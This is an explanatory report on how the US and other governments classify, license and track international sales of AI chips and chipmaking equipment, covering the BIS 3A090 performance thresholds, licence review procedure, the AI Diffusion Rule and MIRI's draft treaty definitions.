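# Tracking and approval of international sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment

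## What is sold, who makes it and why governments control it

AI chips are processors built mainly to train or run AI models. Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips are the best known. A few firms design nearly all AI chips, one firm in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the machines in its factories come mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Governments in these countries can therefore require permission before a chip or a chipmaking machine crosses a border. Since October 2022 the United States has required this for a wide range of sales, chiefly to China. Governments can also try to track the goods after delivery, which is harder. As of December 2026, all such control rests on national law. Several groups have drafted treaties that would involve an international body, but none has been adopted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit,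 published the fullest draft in November 2025.

### One chip, from design to data centre

An H100 begins as a set of files. Engineers at Nvidia specify what the chip must do, work out its circuits in the abstract, and then use design software to produce a physical layout for one particular manufacturing process. Designing an advanced chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Lin reported in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that American firms held 96% of the market for the design software, based on data from about 2021. Lin added that design may be hard to control over the long term because software and intellectual property move more easily than equipment.

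Nvidia's share of the market depends on what is counted. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Nvidia at about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 but over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Grunewald and Phenicie's higher figure, 80 to 95%, leaves out Google, which rents out its own chips (TPUs) instead of selling them. By November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia at about three-fifths of AI computing power. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip) found that Broadcom, which handles TPU production for Google, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

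Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its design files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the processor on discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. One machine lays down a thin film of material and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate onto the coating. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and an etching machine cuts away the material under the gaps. Other machines polish the surface flat, clean it, inspect it for defects and implant substances that change the silicon's electrical properties. The factory repeats these operations to build the chip layer by layer, over hundreds of steps.

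TSMC took a record 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover all types of chips. TSMC's position is much stronger in AI chips, where nearly the entire world supply passes through it, according to Epoch AI.

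Five companies account for an estimated 80–85% of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They are ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the whole market at $136.2 billion in 2025 and ASML's share at $27.5 billion. Only ASML makes the machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine sells for hundreds of millions of dollars.

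The shares below are for 2024 and come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The exceptions are Lin's figure for coating machines, which dates from about 2021, and China's share in polishing, which is for 2023.

| Machine | Job | Main makers | Share of world sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
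| Coating and developing | Applies and develops the light-sensitive layer | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Japan 96% |
| Deposition | Lays down thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
| Dry etching | Cuts the pattern into the film | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Polishing | Flattens the surface | Applied Materials, Hwatsing | US 60%, China almost 11% |
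| Inspection | Finds defects | KLA | No comparable figure |

The processor needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips linked by vertical connections through the silicon, is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Three companies supply nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate that Samsung had $8.7 billion in HBM revenue in the third quarter, compared with $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, 2026).

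The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which mounts them beside the processor on a connecting layer of silicon. TSMC calls this packaging CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and Epoch AI says the company essentially controls the world's capacity for it. Packaging has its own equipment. Saws cut the wafer into separate chips, testers from Advantest and Teradyne pick out the faulty ones, and firms such as Besi, Hanmi and K&S make the machines that assemble the rest, according to the investment writer Baratte.

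A finished H100 is of little use until it is installed in a server. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but Dell, Supermicro and other firms assemble or sell most of them, according to the methodology for Epoch AI's chip sales data. A typical H100 server holds eight chips, while the usual Blackwell system is a rack of 72 that costs more than $3 million. Server makers may sell to data centre operators directly or through distributors. Most chips end up with a few very large owners. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

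### Why few suppliers make control possible

Only a few plants make AI chips, so a government that wants to count the chips has few places to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that an inspector could follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and that states could halt production if tracking failed. Packaging and memory look like the best places to count. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, so an inspector there would see little besides AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside law, commerce and sovereignty. A government would meet those obstacles first, because the Netherlands decides what ASML may ship and Taiwan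 has jurisdiction over most of TSMC's factories.

A monopoly also gives a government more power than a large market share does. If the Netherlands refuses to export an EUV machine, the buyer has no other supplier. Japanese and Dutch firms, however, may be able to fill part of an order for deposition machines that the United States has refused. Controls on most equipment therefore work only when several governments act together, or when one of them can make the others' companies follow its rules.

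Refusing exports also works gradually. The House Select Committee on the CCP stresses that chipmakers depend on toolmakers for maintenance long after a sale. A government can therefore weaken a factory that already has its machines by stopping the servicing. A country that loses access to new AI chips keeps its old ones, but they become outdated within a few years. Epoch AI calculates that the median time between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years.

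All this helps only until the chips leave the factory. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures for the H100 and H200 that work out at about $25,000 each. Because the chips are small and expensive, they are easy to move and worth moving, and each sale after they leave the server maker can add another party to the chain.

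### China's own supply chain

China is the exception to this concentration. Huawei designs AI chips under the name Ascend, SMIC fabricates them, and a chip that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre needs no foreign government's permission. Huawei accounted for 28% of data-centre AI chip shipments in China in the first half of 2026, compared with Nvidia's 34%, according to figures from the research firm IDC that AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites from Reuters.

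Chip counts understate how far Huawei is behind Nvidia, though. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million or so, and that its flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of the B300. Huawei's chips for the year would therefore have roughly one twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's. The paper projects that Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030, mainly because SMIC cannot buy the lithography machines it would need to pack transistors as densely as TSMC does.

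Memory is another weak point for China. Its leading maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), had 9% of world revenue from DRAM, the class of memory that includes HBM, in the third quarter of 2026. *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the research firm Counterpoint expects further pressure on that share as CXMT's rivals ship the newest HBM.

The Chinese supply chain also depends on foreign machines. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, 39% of those companies' revenue. Domestic toolmakers are replacing some of these imports. CSET found that between 2019 and 2024 Chinese firms' share of world sales rose from 2% to 7% in deposition and from under 3% to almost 9% in etching and cleaning, but barely grew in lithography. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) reports early Chinese tools that can make 7-nanometre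 chips, a generation well behind TSMC's best, but describes the lack of close feedback between toolmakers and factories as a barrier. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* confirms that China still makes no EUV machines for sale.

### The vocabulary of permission

Suppose a company in California exports a server with eight H100s to a data-centre firm in Malaysia. If the Malaysian firm later sends the server to a buyer in Vietnam, that is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If it instead hands the server to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, which US rules can also cover even though nothing crosses a border. The newest US rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these controls. It applies to all three kinds of transaction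 and binds whoever holds the chips, even someone who had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An export licence is a government's permission for one particular transfer. BIS might allow the Californian company to send those eight chips to that Malaysian firm for weather forecasting, but the licence would not cover a second server or another customer. Policy often sets the likely answer in advance. Under a presumption of approval, which might apply to a hospital in an allied country, officials grant the application unless they find a particular reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, which might apply to a supplier to a foreign army's research laboratory, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. Diversion is the movement of a controlled good to a buyer, place or use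 that the government did not authorise. The Malaysian firm would be diverting the server if it promised to keep it in Kuala Lumpur and then shipped it to Shenzhen without permission.

### Two aims

A government may control chips to keep a rival behind. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the US controls as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI with military and civilian uses. The controlling country does not limit its own chips, and it can tolerate some leakage because the controls succeed as long as it stays ahead.

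Governments can also use controls to keep every state within an agreed limit. Koopmanschap and Barten start from this aim and reason that if a treaty forbids certain kinds of AI development, any collection of chips large enough to break the treaty must be supervised, whoever owns it. The limit binds exporting and importing countries equally, and a leak matters once there are enough missing chips for a violation, even if the country that received them remains far behind.

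The two aims require many of the same measures, including licences, records and inspections, but pursuing one may hurt the other. CSET considers it almost certain that export controls have raised demand for Chinese-made tools. If so, the effort to hold China back is helping to create a second supply chain, which a later treaty would also have to monitor. The House committee argues, in effect, that this would have happened anyway, because Chinese planners set targets for home-made lithography machines in 2015, long before the broad controls, and tighter limits on sales would not change their goals. The dates support the committee's view of China's intentions, but they do not show how fast Chinese firms would have found customers without the controls. On that point TechInsights supports CSET, reporting that Chinese vendors gained business as foreign suppliers cut back after the US-led restrictions.

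### US controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The United States had restricted individual Chinese companies earlier. In 2020, for example, it put SMIC on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Together, Epoch AI, CSET and Morrison Foerster document most of the later steps.

- **October 2022:** BIS places broad controls on advanced AI chips for China.
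- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the rules and bans the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.
- **December 2024:** The Commerce Department adds more Chinese firms to the Entity List, among them the toolmaker Hwatsing.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **April 2025:** The government extends the controls to the H20, another Nvidia chip for China.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
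- **Late 2025:** The government loosens some of the controls, ahead of sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in 2026.
- **Mid-2026:** Bills for a MATCH Act, on equipment controls, await a vote in Congress, as TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* records.
- **19 November 2026:** A BIS rule on remote access and chip design takes effect and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **December 2026:** The November rule is in force while BIS takes public comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027.

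## Which chips and machines need approval

Under US rules, an exporter first classifies the goods. The Commerce Control List gives each kind of controlled good an Export Control Classification Number, which determines the destinations that require a licence. The first digit stands for the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security), and the letter stands for the type of item (A for equipment and components, B for the machines that make and test them, D for software). AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

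The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created these two classes in October 2022, in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Many other products, such as encryption devices, have their own classification numbers and may also contain an AI chip. At first, BIS covered them with a general phrase about any listed item that met the same performance limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) named nine classes of such products and gave each a paragraph ending in ".z" for versions that contain a controlled chip.

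### Calculating a chip's performance

The main measure in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These operations take up most of an AI model's computing time. The formula has a 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their datasheets. The H100's datasheet speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits therefore already includes the doubling, and its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

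Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by length gives similar scores at either setting. BIS gives the example of a chip that scores 4,800 with 600 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If the scores differ, the highest counts. The calculation excludes any speedup from sparsity, a technique that skips zeros. Using Nvidia's advertised H100 figure of 1,979 trillion operations, which includes sparsity, would wrongly double the TPP.

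TPP can also measure the total computing power of a data centre. BIS applies a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s, to data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, uses the TPP formula to define an H100-equivalent and would ban unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

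### The limits in 3A090

The limits below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). None of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists for November 2026 alters them.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
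| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing). Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and a die area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

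BIS needs this second measure because buyers can link small chips together. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into eight equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,978, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so 3A090.a.2 would cover it. If Nvidia cut the design into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,582 and would not be covered, but the buyer would have to connect ten devices to match one H100. Lowering the density by adding idle silicon is expensive. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need more than 2,900 square millimetres of logic to keep its density below 1.6, over three times the area of the H100's die.

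A company based in China generally needs a US licence for chips under 3A090.a or 3A090.b, even if they are delivered to a third country. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that this rule applies to any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Holland & Knight, 2026).

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports of controlled chips to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also meet conditions on supply, security and testing.

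The table's figures for the H200 and AMD's MI325X come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The others are Nvidia's published specifications. The B200 is a Blackwell chip.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Class | Under both January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Just below 3A090.b | Yes |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 3A090.a | Yes |
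| H200 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 3A090.a | Yes |
| MI325X | 1,300 × 16 | 20,800 | 6,000 | 3A090.a | Yes |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 3A090.a | No |

Some chips already on the market fall within the January limits. BIS gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has 99% of the permitted total processing performance (TPP).

### Chips designed to a limit

Nvidia has twice built chips for China to fit the American limits. The October 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so the company slowed its connection to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result to Chinese customers as the A800. It made the same kind of change to the H100 to produce the H800. Both chips could calculate as fast as the originals, but their slower connections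 made it harder to train a model across thousands of them.

In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection test with limits on TPP and density. This change brought the A800, which has a TPP of 4,992, and the H800, which has about the same TPP as an H100, under 3A090.a.

Nvidia next cut the processing speed itself. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the lower limit in 3A090.b.1, and its density of about 2.9 is below the 3.2 in 3A090.b.2. Its TPP is only 15% of the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is almost a fifth higher. A model that writes text has to read its parameters from memory again and again, and the speed of reading often limits how fast it can write. The H20 was therefore good for running models but weak for training them. The forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20, which is roughly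 right for TPP (6.7 times), but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 20% higher.

In April 2025 the government wrote to Nvidia requiring a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or connection bandwidth. It did not change the limits in 3A090 this time. An official can send such a letter quickly, but other companies cannot look up the new limit in a published list.

The January 2026 policy is harder to design around. BIS limited it to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so a manufacturer gains nothing by designing a new chip with a TPP of 20,999. The exporter must also explain any change in specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. BIS did not limit connection speed, the one feature Nvidia had to reduce in 2022, but the exporter must report it.

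This history supports using several measures together. If designers can avoid a rule by reducing one property, they can choose the one their customers will miss least. Using more measures leaves less room for that, but fewer people can apply the resulting rule without a specialist.

### Gaming chips

A graphics card for video games does much the same arithmetic as an AI chip, because drawing a scene and running a neural network both require huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. BIS separates the two partly by purpose. 3A090 covers a chip that is not "designed or marketed" for data centres only if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The exporter of such a chip may be able to use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, created in 2023, instead of a full licence.

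Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs about 661 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of roughly 5,285, above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia then released the RTX 4090 D for China, with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP below the limit. Gaming cards get faster with each generation, so a fixed limit will cover more of them over time.

The purpose test relies on marketing, which the seller controls, and a buyer can put gaming cards in a server however they are marketed. TPP has a similar weakness, since BIS normally uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its own literature. A test based on performance alone would avoid disputes about marketing, but it would also require licences for ordinary consumer goods. BIS uses a mixture of purpose and performance. Scher and colleagues would include hardware that people can effectively repurpose for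 AI, even if it was designed for something else. Their definition would cover the RTX 4090 however it is marketed, but an inspector would have to decide how effective the repurposing must be.

### Classifying a chip at the factory

A contract manufacturer such as TSMC may know little about how its customer will sell a chip. Since January 2025, BIS has required manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centres if it was made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors.

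The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts three kinds of certification to overcome the presumption, but does not accept an end user's promise. A designer that BIS has approved, or that meets its interim criteria, can certify that the chip's TPP and density are below the limits. A manufacturer that packages the chip itself outside China can certify that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can certify the same. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, this limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

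The manufacturer can apply the transistor test without the designer's cooperation, by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres would come to 30 billion and fail. This method overstates the true number, so a chip that passes would also pass on an exact count. The manufacturer can check a borderline case against the design file.

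Designers that want approval must apply by 31 December 2026, a deadline that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended in April. The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), removed some of the ways to avoid the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

### Memory, machines and parts

High-bandwidth memory has its own paragraph, 3A090.c, because a buyer can import it separately and attach it to a domestic processor, such as one of Huawei's. BIS controls memory with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of the package or stack. For a stack of 110 square millimetres, the limit is 220 gigabytes per second. Each of the H200's six stacks supplies about 800. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, only the processor's classification applies.

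The BIS list includes every lithography machine that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which in practice means EUV machines. Whether a machine that uses 193-nanometre light is on the list depends on its resolution and overlay.

The approval rules' limit for resolution, the smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure, is 45 nanometres. The smallest physically possible resolution is a quarter of the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles from which the lens gathers light. The best machines using 193-nanometre light reach an aperture of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer, so their minimum is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Older and newer machines of this type have the same minimum, so they cannot be distinguished by resolution.

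Overlay is the accuracy with which a lithography machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath. A factory without EUV can still make fine patterns by splitting each one over several exposures, but an error of a few nanometres between exposures ruins the circuit. In October 2023 BIS put the most accurate machines, those with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, in one group and those between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres in a second.

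Parts need separate entries because a buyer could otherwise import a machine in pieces, keep an old one running or supply a domestic toolmaker. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a related reason for acting at short notice in 2022, arguing that six months' warning would have let Chinese customers buy key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. Lists also work better when exporting countries share them. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added semiconductor items to match controls that partner governments had adopted.

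### The definitions in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues define goods far more broadly. Their widest category, "advanced computer chips", covers every chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process. AI chips are a subset that includes specialised chips designed primarily for AI and hardware that could be repurposed for it, with no minimum TPP. "AI hardware" adds networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. Chipmaking equipment means anything used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. They don't define high-bandwidth memory separately, but any made on a 28-nanometre or finer process would count as an advanced computer chip.

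The draft leaves a more precise definition of AI chips and a fuller list of machines to later annexes, so negotiators would still have to do much of the work that BIS has done in 3A090. Defining machines by their use is especially imprecise, because the same etching machine can make processors for AI and for cars, and the definition does not make clear whether a machine is covered before it has made either.

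Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so their draft measures whole clusters. If chips in one place or on one fast network could train or run AI models and together exceed the limit, their owner must accept monitoring, whatever the chips were sold as. The draft sets this limit in memory capacity as well as computing speed. This partly addresses the H20 problem, because a chip with a low TPP and a lot of memory can reach the memory limit first. However, the limit does not count memory bandwidth, the H20's main strength.

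### What a broad definition costs

Having no minimum does increase the definition's coverage. Designers cannot avoid control by keeping a chip just below a limit, and buyers cannot avoid it by collecting weaker chips. The definition would probably also cover a new kind of AI hardware as soon as it appeared. Without it, BIS would first have to notice the hardware and write a rule.

Requiring a licence for every shipment of chips finer than 28 nanometres would mostly burden trade that has nothing to do with frontier AI. People buy more than a billion smartphones a year, nearly all with at least one such chip. That is about fifty times the total number of AI chips the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. A phone processor that performs 35 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 280, so 57 of them would equal one H100, and nobody has shown that training a large model on phones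 is practical. Officials would spend their time licensing goods that present almost no risk.

Even the narrower American rules drew complaints of this kind. One commenter on the October 2022 rule said that tens of millions of components and other items would each need analysis, marking or other handling. Another predicted that firms without specialist staff would refuse lawful sales to be safe. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take the business. The Bureau of Industry and Security denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations in 3A090.

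BIS's own paperwork estimates look small by comparison. It expected the January 2025 rule for chip factories to produce 375 more licence applications a year, at about half an hour each, and 1,704 other submissions. BIS was counting forms, while the commenter was counting goods that someone has to check before deciding that no form is needed. A broad definition mainly increases this checking, which companies pay for.

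The burden of the 28-nanometre category therefore depends on the duty attached to it. Counting wafers and chips at the factory would be fairly easy, because a manufacturer already knows which process it used and how many chips it made. Requiring approval each time such a chip crossed a border would burden most of the electronics trade. It would be better to define the category widely for factory records and narrowly, by computing power and memory, for approval. BIS's presumption for 16/14-nanometre chips already works somewhat like this, since a manufacturer can use a transistor count to show that a chip is ordinary and then ship it without an AI-chip licence.

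## How a national government decides a licence

Once an exporter has classified a chip, officials must ask where it is going, who will own it and what the owner plans to use it for. To see how the American procedure works, suppose a data centre company in Malaysia, with a Malaysian parent, orders 1,000 H200s from a US exporter to run AI models for Malaysian banks. At roughly $25,000 a chip, the order is worth about $25 million.

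### From order to application

The H200 is a 3A090.a chip, so the exporter next checks the destination. Since 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there.

The exporter next looks beyond the buyer's name on the order, because the answer can depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The November rule requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The exporter also checks everyone involved against the Entity List and the government's other lists of restricted parties.

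An export can require a licence because of its intended use, even if its destination does not require one. This has long applied to weapons programmes and certain military and intelligence users. The November rule added data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. The Malaysian order totals 15,832,000 TPP, so the buyer would exceed that threshold by renting 758 of its 1,000 chips to Chinese companies. Serving Malaysian banks would not trigger this requirement. After these checks, the exporter files the application through a government website.

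### Review by four departments

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review the application alongside the Commerce Department's BIS. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets out the procedure and timetable for handling disagreements between the agencies. BIS's Export Administration Regulations contain the same timetable.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
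|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 days |
| Recommendations | Defense, Energy and State | 30 days |
| Disagreement | The Commerce official who chairs the Operating Committee | 14 days |
| First appeal by a department | Advisory Committee on Export Policy, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Second appeal | Export Administration Review Board, at cabinet level, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
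| Last appeal | The President | 5 days to appeal |

If a department misses its 30-day deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the Operating Committee's chair decides alone, so Commerce's view prevails unless another department appeals. The periods in the table add up to 90 days, but they exclude time officials spend checking a buyer abroad or seeking assurances from a foreign government. An application can therefore take much longer without anyone missing a deadline.

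In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS took an average of 38 days to process a licence application and denied 2% of 37,943 applications for goods of all kinds, according to figures Reuters published in August 2025. The denial rate excludes applications that BIS returned without a decision and sales that exporters never attempted because they expected a refusal. Reuters also reported that thousands of applications had since stalled, and that one official called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years.

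### Conditions, reports and appeals

BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Officials therefore start with no presumption of approval or denial. The Malaysian company would help its case by showing who owns it, who its customers are and how it guards the building.

Officials can also approve a sale with conditions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out an unusually full list for sales of H200s to China. The buyer must screen its customers and describe its physical security. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are located, in China, Russia or six other places. A customer that trains a model on the chips needs BIS's permission to share the model's weights, the numbers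 that make it up, with users the licence does not name. BIS could ask the Malaysian company for similar promises.

A licence normally lasts four years. The exporter files details of each shipment in a government system and keeps records for five years. BIS can require further reports, such as confirmation of delivery. These records show what the exporter sent and to whom, but officials learn that the goods have since moved only if someone tells them or they check.

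If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it tells the exporter why and allows 20 days for a reply. After a final denial, the exporter has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS. The exporter has little recourse after that, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review.

### An American or a Chinese parent

If the Malaysian company belonged to an American group, the exporter would not need a licence for this order. Morrison Foerster describes an exclusion for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter reports the transaction. A buyer with a Japanese or German parent would not qualify. The government is relying on an American parent to keep control of the chips, although the building, the staff and the local risk of theft could be the same whatever the parent's nationality.

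If the buyer had a Chinese parent, the exporter would need a licence and should expect a refusal. The January 2026 rule keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China but allows case-by-case review for H200s shipped from the United States to China. A Chinese company would therefore have a better chance of getting 1,000 H200s in Shenzhen than in Kuala Lumpur. BIS may prefer direct sales because it can have the chips tested and count them against a cap before they leave the United States.

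### The AI Diffusion Rule

The treatment of countries like Malaysia has changed several times in two years. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to settle the question worldwide with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence for sales to every country, with exceptions based on the buyer's country. It also controlled the weights of some advanced AI models.

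The rule divided countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom (listed by Hogan Lovells) could get chips almost freely if the buyer and any parent company were headquartered within the group. Countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained barred from buying them. All other countries, including Malaysia, India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier.

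Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the limits for the middle tier of countries. Each company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Each country could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies could exceed these caps by meeting security and reporting standards, but they could keep no more than 25% of their AI chips in middle-tier countries overall and no more than 7% of their computing power in any one of them.

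Under these limits, the Malaysian company could have bought its 1,000 H200s without a licence. Carnegie thought the exception was too generous because one buyer could set up several shell companies and order 1,700 chips through each. It proposed a limit of about 300 H100-equivalents, doubling each year for three years. The Malaysian order would then have needed a licence in the first two years. A lower limit catches more of these schemes, but it also means more small, honest buyers must apply to officials who may already have a backlog.

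India and Israel, both friendly to the United States, complained about being placed in the middle tier, and chip companies objected to the whole rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### A year and a half without a replacement

BIS had no complete replacement ready when it announced that it would stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. That requirement included an older rule, in force since November 2023, under which exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. After the announcement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether they still needed a licence for those sales.

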